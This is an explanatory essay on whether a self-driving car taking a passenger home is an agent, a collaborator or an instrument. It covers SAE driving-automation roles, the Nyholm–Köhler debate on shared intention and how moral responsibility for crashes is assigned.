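# Who is the agent when a self-driving car takes a passenger home? Intention and responsibility in automated driving

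## What does each party do when a passenger tells a car to drive home?

In a self-driving car, software does the driving for at least part of a trip. Some of these cars belong to private owners, who often still have to watch the road. Others are taxis that a company runs with no human driver on board. Philosophers disagree about who drives when such a car takes somebody home. It could be the passenger, the car, the two of them together, or the company. The answer matters for whether a car can intend anything and for who should be held responsible for a crash.

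In an invented example, a passenger gets into a self-driving car after work and taps "home" on the screen. The car picks a route, gives way to a cyclist, changes lanes before a turn, and stops at her door. Nothing goes wrong. The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also starts from trips that go as planned, and says that much of the earlier discussion concerned accidents.

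### Destination, route and driving

The passenger chooses the destination. As Nyholm points out, somebody who needs groceries, not the car, decides to go to the grocery store. The person who decides doesn't have to be in the car, though. An owner could send an empty car to the airport to bring the family home.

At the other end of the scale is the moment-to-moment driving, which engineers call the dynamic driving task. The term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. SAE International, the association of engineers that publishes it, defines the task as the "real-time operational and tactical functions" needed to drive a vehicle on the road. Operational functions are the split-second corrections to steering, brakes and accelerator that keep a car in its lane. Tactical functions are decisions such as when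 to overtake or how fast to go. In the invented trip, the dynamic driving task includes noticing the cyclist, slowing down, signalling, changing lanes and pulling up at the door. All of this is done by the driving system, the hardware and software that perceive the road and steer, brake and accelerate the car.

The definition explicitly excludes "strategic" functions, such as scheduling trips and choosing destinations and waypoints. This wording appears in the April 2021 edition, which is still SAE International's current one. So a system can perform the whole dynamic driving task without choosing where the car goes or when it leaves.

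The definition of the dynamic driving task does not mention route choice by name, but in a later discussion SAE International counts picking the best route as strategic, along with deciding whether, when and where to travel. Route choice therefore falls outside the dynamic driving task, even though software chooses the route in the invented trip and the passenger may never look at the map. SAE's reason is that the user determines these matters even where navigation software partly automates them. In a taxi or delivery fleet, software may set the timing, the route and even the destination, in line with purposes that "the user" has defined. Here the user is the person or company that dispatches the cars, not the passenger.

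Nyholm divides the roles differently from SAE. He discusses a car that its owner has bought but its maker still monitors and updates, and suggests that the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means. This groups the route with the driving, since both are means of getting home, whereas SAE groups it with the destination. Neither division is a mistake, but anyone who reports that "the passenger decides where the car goes" should make clear whether that includes the route.

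SAE International's J3016 vocabulary lists three "primary actors" in driving: the human user, the driving system, and the rest of the vehicle's equipment. An actor here is anything with a role in the task, including equipment such as the brakes, so the label does not make the driving system an agent in the philosophical sense. SAE also discourages the word "self-driving" and warns that "driver" may mean something else in law. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy and report a mismatch between what it offers and what its audience understands and needs. They want it revised, but concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to find.

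### Who has to watch the road

How much the person in the car must do depends on the system. SAE grades driving automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the human must supervise it by watching how it performs, stepping in when it does something inappropriate, and doing whatever driving it leaves undone. If the invented trip takes place in a private Level 2 car, the woman who tapped "home" has to see the cyclist too, and brake if the car does not. SAE International calls her the driver, not a passenger. She stays the driver even if she spends the whole trip on her phone, because SAE assigns roles by the design of the system rather than by what people do.

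In a driverless taxi she has no such duty. These cars work at Level 4, which means the system performs the entire driving task within certain limits, such as inside one city. If it fails or reaches those limits, it must bring the car to a safe stop without human help. SAE defines a passenger as a user in the vehicle "who has no role in the operation of that vehicle". She may have a lever or button to stop the car, but using it does not make her a driver.

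Level 3 lies between these cases. The human may stop watching the road but has to remain able to take over when the system signals. The roles can also change during a journey. Someone may drive to the freeway, become a passenger while a Level 4 system drives on it, and become the driver again at the exit.

Philosophers use the word "supervise" more broadly than engineers do. SAE applies it only to a human driver overseeing the system in real time at Levels 1 and 2. Nyholm also counts the engineers who monitor a fleet's performance and update its software. In his sense, a driverless taxi has supervisors even if none of them is watching the road when the cyclist appears.

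### The people who are not in the car

The maker of the driving system decides in advance how the cars respond to cyclists in general, including how much room to leave and how hard to brake, within traffic rules that lawmakers have set. If the cars keep making the same error, the maker changes the software.

A driverless taxi also needs a fleet operator. According to SAE International, the operator usually checks that each car is fit for service, switches on its driving system and sends it out, authorises trips, answers to the police and other authorities while the car is in use, and repairs it. One company may do all of this, or several may share it. The Straits Times reports in *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* that Chinese firms expanding abroad have mostly supplied the driving technology and left other parts of the business to carmakers, ride-hailing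 platforms and local fleet operators. "The company" can therefore refer to three or four separate companies.

Remote staff may do either of two jobs. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets something it cannot handle. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The assistant may also supply a new path around road works. In both cases the driving system still does all the driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car from a distance, and SAE does not count that as automation. If the invented trip had run into road works, a remote driver who stepped in would have helped to drive the passenger home, but a remote assistant would not have.

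In late 2026, driverless trips home are routine in some cities but unavailable in most. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week earlier this year and serves 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September. Waymo's cars cannot currently use California freeways because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them on November 11 for repeatedly entering active construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Tesla offers driverless rides only in Texas and Florida,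 but its registered fleet in Texas grew from 42 cars in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, has reached 30 cities. Baidu (2026) reports fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, and tests in London and Hong Kong. Germany is further behind. Waymo plans to start there by mapping streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

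### Agents, goals and intentions

The philosophical dispute depends on a few ordinary words used in fairly narrow senses. An agent is something we can correctly describe as pursuing its goals according to how it represents the world. Nyholm borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a robot moves around a room, looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them into a bucket. When it finds none, it keeps moving. Even if the robot can do nothing else, Nyholm holds that it has agency of the most basic kind.

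The same description seems to fit the car when it gives way. Its sensors detect the cyclist, its internal model of the surroundings includes her, and it slows down while still heading home. The description fits conventional cruise control much less well, since cruise control holds its speed whatever is on the road ahead. Someone who thinks the car is not an agent can accept these facts and still deny that the car is literally pursuing a goal.

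A goal is a result that an agent adjusts its behaviour to reach. If the usual street is closed and the car takes another, that is some evidence that home was the goal and the usual street only a way of getting there. The car also pursues smaller goals that serve the larger one, such as being in the left-hand lane before the turn.

An intention is a commitment to doing something or bringing something about, which is more than wanting it. The passenger may want ice cream all the way home without intending to get any. But she has settled on going home, and if the car stopped two streets short, she would probably walk the rest of the way. Theories differ on what else an intention requires, such as a plan or a conscious mind, and much of the disagreement about cars comes from these differences. An agent does not intend everything that follows from its actions. When the car slows for the cyclist,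 a van behind it loses ten seconds. That delay is a side effect, a result that an agent foresees or causes but does not aim at.

A small child fetching a toy and a dog fetching a stick are both agents, but neither can be morally responsible for what it does. Philosophers call such beings minimal agents. A moral agent, such as the passenger or an engineer at the company, can be responsible. According to Nyholm, a responsible agent can understand an objection to what it is doing and then defend its conduct or change it. He holds that a self-driving car cannot do this.

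### Three senses of "responsible"

Suppose the car had knocked the cyclist down. "Who was responsible?" could then be a question about causes, blame or the law. The software that braked late was causally responsible, at least in part, and perhaps so was a patch of ice, though nobody would blame the ice. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and only a moral agent can deserve it, such as an engineer who knew about the late braking and kept quiet, or a supervising driver who was reading her messages. Legal responsibility means being liable or subject to punishment under the law, and it can fall on a company even where no individual did anything blameworthy.

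In May 2016, a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the car died. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but also promised to improve its sensors' ability to detect moving objects in strong sunlight. Nyholm takes the promise as a way of admitting that the product may have been part of the cause, even though Tesla denied legal responsibility and perhaps moral responsibility as well.

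### Five ways to describe the trip

Everyone can agree on who tapped the screen and which system turned the wheel, and still disagree about who drove home. There are five main readings:

- The car is a mere tool, like a bicycle, and the only agents involved are people.
- The car acts alone, and the passenger merely tells it where to go and sits in it.
- The car and the passenger act together, as Nyholm holds, even if the car does most of the work.
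- The car is an agent, but one that the passenger uses for her own purpose, as Sebastian Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, argues in reply to Nyholm.
- The company is the driver, and it takes the passenger home by means of its software and staff, much as an ordinary taxi firm does by means of its employees.

The word "tool" is also used outside philosophy. Claire Sands, Waymo's public affairs manager, told an audience in San Antonio that the service is "simply a tool that people can use", Texas Public Radio reports. She was talking about how people might fit driverless rides into their lives, which doesn't require a view on whether the software is an agent. Some of the readings are also compatible. For example, a court could treat Waymo as the driver without deciding whether the car acts. A reading that suits the taxi may not suit the private car, where a human in the driver's seat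 has to be ready to brake for the cyclist.

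## Are the passenger and the car driving home together?

Nyholm thinks the passenger and the car are driving home together. He came to this view while writing about crashes. Other philosophers had described self-driving cars as making decisions by themselves, and Mark Coeckelbergh had even written that when a human uses one, "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine." If so, a crash might leave nobody to blame, since the humans did not drive and a car cannot be held responsible. Nyholm agrees that the car is a fairly sophisticated agent but denies that it acts on its own.

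### A ladder of agency

Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do, whereas philosophers of action often start by asking whether behaviour was intentional and what reasons the agent had for it. He does not object to that approach in general, but thinks that with machines it is better to look at functions first. So he credits the car with goals, representations and rules, but does not argue that it has intentions. Much of the later dispute comes from that choice.

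The lowest level is basic agency, which Pettit's bucket-filling robot has. The next is principled agency, in which rules limit how the agent may pursue its goal, just as a footballer who wants the ball in the net may not carry it there. The third level adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches the agent and can stop it or take over. Nyholm calls this "supervised and deferential" agency, which Köhler shortens to "supervised agency".

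The highest level is responsible agency, which requires the ability to answer criticism. Critic and agent are on a more equal footing than referee and player, because responsible agents owe each other reasons, whereas a referee can order a player off the field. An agent may reach any of these levels in one area of activity, which for the car is traffic, and be helpless everywhere else.

Nyholm places the car on the third rung, but not the fourth. It has basic agency because it pursues a destination, and principled agency because its programming makes it keep to traffic rules. It also has a supervisor, either the person in the driver's seat or the engineers at the company. An engineer who changes the software a month later supervises the car much less directly than a referee supervises a game, but Köhler accepts that the car is supervised, and little in their dispute depends on it.

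A small child is in much the same position. It can follow its parents' rules, but it probably can't yet argue about whether the rules are good ones. Nyholm compares the car and the child with an adult:

| Can it exercise or take on ... | Self-driving car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but also agency without a supervisor |
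| Responsible agency | No | No | Yes |
| Independent action | No | Yes | Yes |
| Action together with others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The role of responsible authority over others | No | No | Yes |

The child can do far more kinds of things than the car, but they differ in only one row of the table, the one about independent action. Nyholm needs an argument for that difference.

### Playing, raking leaves and robbing a bank

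Nyholm distinguishes individual from collaborative agency using two examples of parents supervising a child. In the first, a child plays with its toys while its parents keep an eye on it. The parents could step in, so the child's agency is supervised, but the child is playing because it wants to. Nyholm therefore counts this as individual agency, meaning that the child is doing something on its own. In the second, a parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure it does the job properly. The goal is now the parent's, so Nyholm counts this as collaborative agency, which he defines as doing something together with somebody else. He does so even if the child does most of the work.

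Nyholm thinks the car's agency is collaborative, like that of the child with the rake, because people set its goals, from the destination to the traffic rules, and can stop it, take over or change how it drives. Unlike the child, who can drop the rake and go back to playing, the car has no activity of its own to return to, which presumably explains the "no" in the row about independence. Nyholm limits the claim to machines that people can control and update, or at least stop. He concedes that if people lost control of a robot, it would no longer make sense to see it as collaborating with them.

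For Nyholm, an action is collaborative when the agent's supervisor is also the one whose goal the agent serves. Supervision alone is not enough, since a child at play is supervised too. This is a strong principle, and it seems to cover prisoners who break stones under guard. They serve a goal they did not choose, and the guards watch them and would step in, but hardly anyone would say that the guards and the prisoners are breaking stones together. Raking leaves sounds more like a joint project, but perhaps only because we imagine a willing child and a parent with a second rake.

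Nyholm introduces responsibility with another example, in which an adult and a child rob a bank. It was the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. Nyholm holds the adult responsible because the adult initiated the robbery, supervises and manages it, and is the only moral agent of the two.

Nyholm then describes a case that Köhler calls "Driver", modelled on the fatal Tesla crash. A human travels in a car in autopilot mode, supervises the driving, and would take over or give different instructions if necessary. By the engineers' definitions this human is a driver, not a passenger, although Köhler uses both words. Here too, the party that does most of the work, the car, cannot be responsible but the human can, so Nyholm assigns responsibility to the human.

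The two cases are alike, but Nyholm describes the adult and the child as robbing the bank "together", while the human in "Driver" only travels in the car and supervises it. The robbery may show that when two agents act together and only one is a moral agent, that one is responsible, but it cannot show that the human and the car act together. Nyholm's only support for saying they do is the example of the raking child.

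### What it takes to do something together

Köhler accepts that the car has supervised agency, and he agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the bank robbery and in "Driver". But he denies that the human and the car act together. He thinks the human is responsible because she uses the car as an instrument.

Köhler starts from the difference between two people who go for a walk together and two who happen to walk next to each other. A bystander might not be able to tell the pairs apart. Philosophers who write about acting together agree that only the first pair has a shared intention, though they disagree about what a shared intention is. Köhler thinks Nyholm is talking about the same phenomenon, because of how Nyholm defines collaborative agency and the works he cites for it.

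Of the main theories, Köhler thinks that Michael Bratman's gives Nyholm the best chance, because it leaves room at least in principle for minimal agents. Suppose that Anna and Ben are driving to the coast. According to Bratman, they share an intention to do so if and only if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that they drive to the coast, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it in accordance with and because of both of these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
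3. The first two conditions are common knowledge between them.

Because the first condition says "they", Anna does not meet it if she intends only to get to the coast herself and Ben's car happens to be going there. The second condition rules out cases in which one of them bypasses the other's intention, such as when Anna locks Ben in the back and drives him there. Subplans are the details that each has in mind, and they mesh if some way of making the trip would fit them all. Anna can plan to avoid the highway while Ben plans to stop for lunch, but if Ben insists on the highway, their subplans do not mesh. Common knowledge means that each knows about the intentions, knows that the other knows, and so on.

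Nothing in the description of "Driver" requires the human and the car each to intend that they drive home together. Köhler proposes another reading, in which the human gives a command, the car then intends to drive to a certain destination, and the human intends to use the car to get home. He points out that the car would still do exactly the job people want it to do.

On that reading, neither the car nor the passenger meets the first condition. The car intends to reach an address, but not to travel there with anyone. It could have the same intention with empty seats, as when an owner sends it to the airport to fetch the family. The passenger's intention includes the car, but only as an intention to go by bus includes a bus. The second condition also fails, because it requires intentions that respond to those in the first, and neither party has those. The third fails because nobody can know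 something that is not the case.

Sharing an intention depends on the passenger as well as the car. Suppose engineers built a car that really did intend that it and its passenger drive home together. If the passenger still thought of it as a small bus, they would not share an intention. So the objection does not depend on cars being too simple. It applies equally to an ordinary taxi, where the passenger intends to get home by taxi and the human driver intends to take a customer to an address. Afterwards, the passenger would normally say "the taxi driver took me home" rather than "we drove home together".

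Köhler expects the same to hold for most uses of AI in the near future. People will want machines to perform services for them, which machines can do without sharing an intention with anyone. His example is a Google car, which only has to take its passengers to their destination.

### Obligations, we-intentions and chains of command

Other theories of shared intention support Nyholm's view even less. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention have committed themselves to each other, so each owes the other certain actions and is entitled to the other's. If Anna turns back halfway to the coast without telling Ben, he can complain that she had no right to. Köhler argues that only beings with the capacities of a moral agent can have such obligations, and so that no minimal agent could share an intention.

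Gilbert says that these obligations are of their own kind, not moral ones. Köhler replies that this changes nothing, since someone who breaks them is open to criticism in much the same way as someone who breaks a moral obligation. Nyholm would find that hard to dispute, because by his own account the car cannot respond to criticism. A small child probably can't either, at least not as an adult can, so Gilbert's theory might rule out the raking as well as the ride. It is a little awkward that one of the two works Nyholm cites when he introduces collaborative agency is Gilbert's essay on walking together.

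In John Searle's theory, people who go for a walk together each have a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we intend to go for a walk". A we-intention does not reduce to anything simpler, such as an ordinary intention about two people. Searle regards we-intentions as biological, so on his account cars, which are not alive, cannot have them.

Someone sympathetic to Nyholm's view might want to keep the we-intentions and drop the biological requirement. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, reject such requirements and suggest that the way living things meet the conditions for agency is only one way of meeting them. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't help much with Searle's theory. Köhler points out that if we-intentions are primitive, nobody has an informative criterion for deciding whether a given machine has one. Dropping the biological requirement would therefore stop the theory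 from excluding the car without giving any reason to include it.

Nyholm could also object that Bratman's theory is about the wrong sort of group. Anna and Ben are equals, whereas Nyholm writes about hierarchies, in which some agents work under the authority of others. Köhler answers with Scott Shapiro's suggested extension of the theory. Anna and Ben must still be engaged in a shared activity, but now one of them has authority over the other in it. If Anna is in charge, she intends that Ben adopt her orders as subplans and revise his other subplans to fit. Ben intends to do this, and both intentions are common knowledge.

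Shapiro's extension changes only how the subplans come to mesh, with the subordinate adjusting to the superior instead of both adjusting to each other. A self-driving car seems able to do this, since it works a stop at the pharmacy into its route if the passenger tells it to. But both participants must still intend that they act together, and on Köhler's reading of "Driver" they don't. Shapiro's own proposal is weaker and requires only that the participants accept a shared plan, but Köhler replies that one can just as easily read "Driver" without a shared plan.

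### Does the other reading refute Nyholm?

Köhler's example refutes the general principle that serving a supervisor's goal is enough for acting together, provided that acting together requires a shared intention. A single case in which an agent serves its supervisor's goal without the two acting together disproves the principle, even if the case is hypothetical.

Köhler states his target slightly differently, as the claim that supervised agency is sufficient for acting together. Nyholm does not hold that, since the child at play in his example is supervised but acts alone. But this difference does not weaken Köhler's argument, because in his reading of "Driver" the car also serves the human's goal by driving where she told it to.

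The description of "Driver" fits both readings, so it cannot settle whether the human and the car are in fact acting together. Köhler is careful to say that these are not, "or at least do not need to be", cases of acting together. In a note he adds that he does not deny that a human and an AI system could meet all three of Bratman's conditions. The system would need a functional architecture that gave it the right sort of intention, and he takes no position on whether this is feasible. He claims only that such an architecture is unlikely in most applications and seems to be absent even from Nyholm's own cases.

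His reason is that the car can do its job without such an intention. Engineers seldom build in something that does nothing for the product, so this is decent evidence, but it is not conclusive. It would be evidence for the intention if the car gave up the trip when the passenger got out at a red light and walked off. A car that intended that they get home would no longer have a reason to continue, while a car whose goal is an address would drive on without her.

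But even a car that noticed and stopped might be treating her only as cargo, just as a delivery van might stop because a parcel had fallen out. On Bratman's account, the car could be her partner only if it relied on her intentions and not merely on her presence. A supervised car that hands control to her at a confusing junction comes closer to this than a driverless taxi does, because its designers assumed that she would do her part. But the designers made that assumption, and it would take a further argument to show that the car itself intends that they drive home.

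Nyholm could also deny that collaboration requires a shared intention, since his account is about functions. He might say that by "collaboration" he just means pursuing a goal for somebody who sets it and supervises its pursuit. "Driver" would then be a collaboration by definition. But Nyholm also wants to draw on existing theories of responsibility for what people do together, and it is less clear that those theories apply under the wider definition. The guards and the prisoners would be collaborating too, and nobody would want to divide responsibility between them as if they were partners.

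Part of the trouble is that Nyholm considers only two options, acting alone and acting together with someone else. He is surely right that the car lacks the independence of the military robot in his example, which appears out of nowhere and joins a battle. But a horse carrying its rider home lacks that independence too, and we can say so without supposing that the horse shares the rider's plans. Köhler has a third option, use as an instrument, which lets him agree that the human is in charge while denying that the car is her partner.

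### Nyholm's later work

Nyholm does not seem to have answered Köhler directly. His book *Humans and Robots* appeared in 2020, the same year as Köhler's article, and keeps the main elements of his earlier view. According to Sand's review of the book, titled *Sven Nyholm* (2020), Nyholm again compares machines and their users with children and parents when discussing who is responsible when the machines fail. He also distinguishes several types of human-robot collaboration.

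One theme of Nyholm's book might help him respond to Köhler. Sand reports that Nyholm doubts the question "is this robot an agent?" always has a clear answer, and that he treats it as a normative question connected with worries about responsibility. Since people already tend to see robots as humanlike, he recommends looking for acceptable ways to interpret them as agents of some sort.

Nyholm could defend the collaboration thesis in the same spirit, as advice about how to describe the ride rather than a discovery about what goes on inside the car. He already leans that way in the original article, where he says that for driving we should want machines that defer to people and work with them, whereas someone who wanted a robot companion might prefer a more independent one.

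Köhler's reading would then be rival advice, and the question would be which description serves people better. Sand raises the difficulty for the book that the only acceptable interpretation of a robot may be that it is not an agent, whatever people are inclined to think. The same difficulty applies here, since the only acceptable description of the ride may be that the passenger is using the car.

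There is no sign of a reply in more recent titles. *Research Group Sven Nyholm*, a page of the Munich Center for Machine Learning, lists publications by Nyholm and his group from 2023 to October 2026, including the book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, and his reply to a review of it by a different critic, Mizrahi. None of the titles mentions Köhler or shared intention, though a chapter could still discuss the matter.

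### Partnership on easier terms

Strasser and Wilby propose a minimal kind of joint action that requires less of a machine, with different conditions for the human and the machine. They think that some interactions between the two are neither tool use nor fully social. They argue that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without the large and coherent network of beliefs that philosophers such as Donald Davidson require of an agent.

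*From tools to social agents* presents the same idea and sets out minimal conditions of agency and coordination for artificial participants. *Quasi-Sociality* (Strasser and Schwitzgebel 2023) applies it to language models, the software behind chatbots, and discusses whether future ones might be "junior participants" in joint actions with humans.

A car might well qualify as a junior participant if its limited mind were the only obstacle. But Strasser and Wilby keep one of Bratman's requirements, that both parties intend the end. They imagine two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them only because Gordon Ramsay is pointing a gun at him. They say this isn't truly collaborative, because he doesn't intend the end. Köhler could agree with everything they say about minimal minds. He objects to what "Driver" assumes about the content of the two intentions, and a lower standard for having intentions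 doesn't answer that objection.

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Miller (2025) requires a common end rather than intentions about "us". For example, when two men lift a piano onto a truck, each lifts his side in the belief that the other is lifting too, and both do it so that the piano will be on the truck. Each also has true beliefs about what the other is doing and why, and knows that the other has such beliefs. It matters to Miller that neither can reach the end alone. If two soldiers both fire at an attacking drone that either could bring down by himself, they have the same end, but it is not yet a collective one, because neither soldier's having that end depends on the other's having it.

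Miller holds that robots have no beliefs or intentions, so strictly speaking they cannot take part in joint action. He thinks they can take part in something analogous, a "joint doing", in which a human acts for an end, a robot does something to serve a function that people have programmed into it, and the same state of affairs fulfils both. At first sight the ride home qualifies, because the passenger wants to be at home, the car's function is to bring her there, and her arrival fulfils both.

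Miller's example of two robots lifting a piano makes it more doubtful that the passenger and the car drive home together. He says the robots lift it jointly only if neither is merely assisting the other or under the other's direction. If the same condition applies to a human and a robot, a car that follows its passenger's instructions fails it. For Nyholm, the passenger's authority over the car makes the ride a collaboration, but under Miller's condition that authority would prevent the ride from being a joint doing.

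The passenger and the car also depend on each other unevenly. In a driverless taxi, she cannot get home unless the car drives, but the car needs nothing more from her once she has tapped the screen to start the ride. In a supervised car, the driving system needs her to watch the road, but she could switch it off and drive home herself.

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, are more willing to say that humans and machines act together. They classify interactions by whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether humans have fully anticipated what the machine may do. A vacuum robot that keeps its distance from people shares no goal with them and only coordinates with them. When a human defines a common goal, the two collaborate if the human has programmed the whole range of possibilities, and cooperate if the machine can also do things that nobody anticipated.

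In their imaginary example of cooperation, scientists on Earth and a rover on an unexplored planet learn something that neither would have found alone. The rover runs on solar power but takes a winding route through the shade. The baffled scientists try to steer it into the sun. It warns them that this is not the best route, and they decide to let it carry on. Months later they find that unknown energy fields on the sunny route would have drained it.

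A ride home would be collaboration or cooperation, depending on how far the engineers can foresee what the driving software will do. Schmidt and Loidolt call both joint action, and partnership in a weak sense. The machine has to process information about what the human is doing and use it to pursue the common goal, but it does not need a commitment to her or any experience of a "we". Schmidt and Loidolt therefore think that theories like Bratman's suit machines, whereas theories like Searle's and Gilbert's seem to require conscious participants. They also think that Bratman's type of theory leaves out much of what matters when humans act together. For them, full partnership requires consciousness, empathy and a partner whom one can treat as an end in itself.

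This weak sense of "joint" is easy to satisfy, because a goal counts as shared whenever the human defines it and the machine works towards it. Köhler can accept that the ride is joint in this sense, since on his reading too the human gives the car its destination and the car pursues it. Schmidt and Loidolt themselves say that even cooperating machines remain "tools serving human purposes", and Miller calls robots instruments. So the passenger and the car can be driving home together in this sense while she uses it as an instrument. Nyholm could still call the ride a "collaboration", but that would no longer give him a reason to prefer theories of shared responsibility to Köhler's simpler account.

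There may also be a practical reason to use the word "partner" sparingly. Schmidt and Loidolt warn that people who call a machine a partner may tacitly credit it with features it lacks. They prefer to speak of a machine's reliability, which we can measure, rather than trust, which involves beliefs about somebody's good will. The difference could matter a good deal to a person who is supposed to be watching the road. She needs to know how often the car misses cyclists, but if she thinks of it as a partner, she might trust it to have seen one.

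## Who is responsible if the passenger uses an agent as an instrument?

People have long used agents that cannot be responsible for anything. They ride horses, plough with cattle, keep cats to catch mice, and use dogs to guard houses or sniff out drugs. If a horse kicks a passer-by, we ask whether the rider was careless or the seller hid the horse's habit of kicking, instead of blaming the horse.

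Köhler thinks the same questions settle who is responsible for a self-driving car. In his terms, the horse is an instrument because the rider, a moral agent, uses it for a purpose. It can be an instrument even though it has its own goals and decides where to put its feet. His claim is about moral responsibility for harm, not legal liability or credit for trips that go well.

### What breeders, sellers and users owe

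Köhler doesn't work out a complete set of norms, but he mentions enough to show what he has in mind. His versions for AI are general, so most of the details about cars below illustrate what they would require.

Anyone who sells a police dog must first train it well enough for police work and check that the training succeeded. The maker of a driving system likewise has to train and test it for the roads it will drive on. A system that can handle city streets may not be ready for freeways. Users have a similar duty. A dog handler must make sure that the dog's training suits the job, and a car owner shouldn't use a system outside a primary school if it was designed for highways.

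The trainer must also give the user reasonable control. A guard dog should let go when its handler tells it to, and a car that needs supervision should give up control as soon as the driver brakes. The handler has to use this control to protect bystanders, just as a supervising driver has to watch for cyclists. A passenger in a driverless taxi can at most stop the car, so she has much less responsibility for protecting bystanders.

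Someone who sells an animal has to tell the buyer about the risks and make sure the buyer knows how to handle it. A carmaker that knows its cameras work badly in low sun therefore has to tell the owners. Owners also have to find out about the risks themselves, and an owner who ignored every warning can't plead ignorance after a crash.

Even a well-trained dog with a competent handler may be too dangerous for some jobs. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Users must also not increase the risk, for example by mistreating the dog until it bites. A comparable misuse of a car might be fitting a gadget that mimics hands on the steering wheel so that the driver can nap.

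Köhler thinks these norms follow from more general considerations about instruments: how much control people have, how risky the use is, and how much harm could result. Since designers have far more control over an AI system than a breeder has over a dog, he concludes that stricter norms apply to them. He says the same about users, because he thinks they have more control over AI than over animals and can better assess its risks.

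That last claim is doubtful for many passengers. An experienced rider knows what frightens her horse and can feel it tense up, but someone who orders a driverless taxi knows almost nothing about its software, which may have changed overnight. The claim fits fleet operators much better, because they can study the records of thousands of trips.

### Does it matter whether the instrument is an agent?

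Suppose somebody can do a job with either a dog or a machine that is not an agent and whose behaviour is partly random. Either way, there is a five percent chance that an innocent bystander gets hurt. Köhler sees no moral difference between the two that could affect who is responsible. He admits that he has no space to argue for this in general and relies on the example to make it plausible.

The example is convincing as far as the bystander is concerned. She has the same complaint against anyone who exposed her to a five percent risk, whatever its source. Other objections we might have to using the dog, such as the danger to the dog, don't make its owner any more or less responsible for her injury.

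Agency can still matter indirectly, because it can change the risk. A car that looks for another way home when a street is closed may end up in a lane full of children, while a machine that stopped would not. The risks can also be distributed differently. If one guard dog has a bad temper, most others probably don't, but thousands of cars with the same software may all make the same mistake. So we need to know what the instrument is like to estimate the risk, but once we have the estimate, it makes no further difference whether we call the instrument an agent.

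Responsibility therefore doesn't depend on whether the car has intentions. The same norms about training, control, information and risk apply whether the passenger or the company is using a minimal agent with intentions or a complicated machine without them. On Köhler's alternative reading of the trip, the car intends to drive to an address, but his account of responsibility would still hold if that were false. He notes that Nyholm's account, by contrast, relies on substantial assumptions in the philosophy of action and mind.

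It still matters whether the car is a moral agent. Like most philosophers who write about the subject, Köhler assumes that current AI systems are not moral agents. He thinks that if a car were one, we should judge it as we judge an ordinary adult.

### What if nobody could have predicted the harm?

Some philosophers think the car's agency makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. People are usually responsible only for what they could control and foresee. A driving system that learns from data may do something that neither its designers nor its users expected, so perhaps none of them is responsible for the result. Lawyers face a similar difficulty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that conduct counts as negligent or reckless only if the harm was foreseeable, and doubts whether this requirement suits AI agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable.

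Köhler's answer depends on how unpredictable the system is. Nobody can predict the moves of a chess engine that plays better than any human, but this is harmless because the worst it can do is lose. But someone who sends an armed robot into combat, knowing that they can't predict what it will do, is reckless. They are therefore responsible if it kills the wrong people, even though they couldn't foresee what it would do.

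Makers of self-driving cars test them until they can be reasonably confident about how the cars will behave, although they can't rule out every harmful mistake. Köhler compares such a car to a reliable attack dog, which might still bite the wrong person. If the users knew about the risk, they are often responsible, depending on how large it was and whether the designers did their part. But if the risk was low enough and everybody took due care, he calls the harm an accident. There is then no responsibility gap, because a gap exists only if somebody ought to be responsible, and nobody ought to be responsible for a genuine accident.

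This seems right for a single careful owner, but it is harder to apply to a large fleet. Suppose that each ride has a one in ten million chance of badly injuring someone. A passenger can reasonably ignore that risk. A company that provides 500,000 rides a week, roughly as many as Waymo, should expect one such injury every twenty weeks. It can't know which ride will cause the injury, but it can hardly call the injury a surprise. On Köhler's view, the company's responsibility then depends on whether it may impose that risk at all, which might depend on how many people human drivers would have injured on the same trips.

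Designers may also have good reason to think a system is reliable and turn out to be wrong. This is an awkward case between the chess engine and the attack dog. Köhler would presumably ask whether better testing would have revealed the fault. That is a sensible question, but people may disagree about how much testing was enough, and calling the failure an accident doesn't settle that disagreement.

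### Treating cars like dogs

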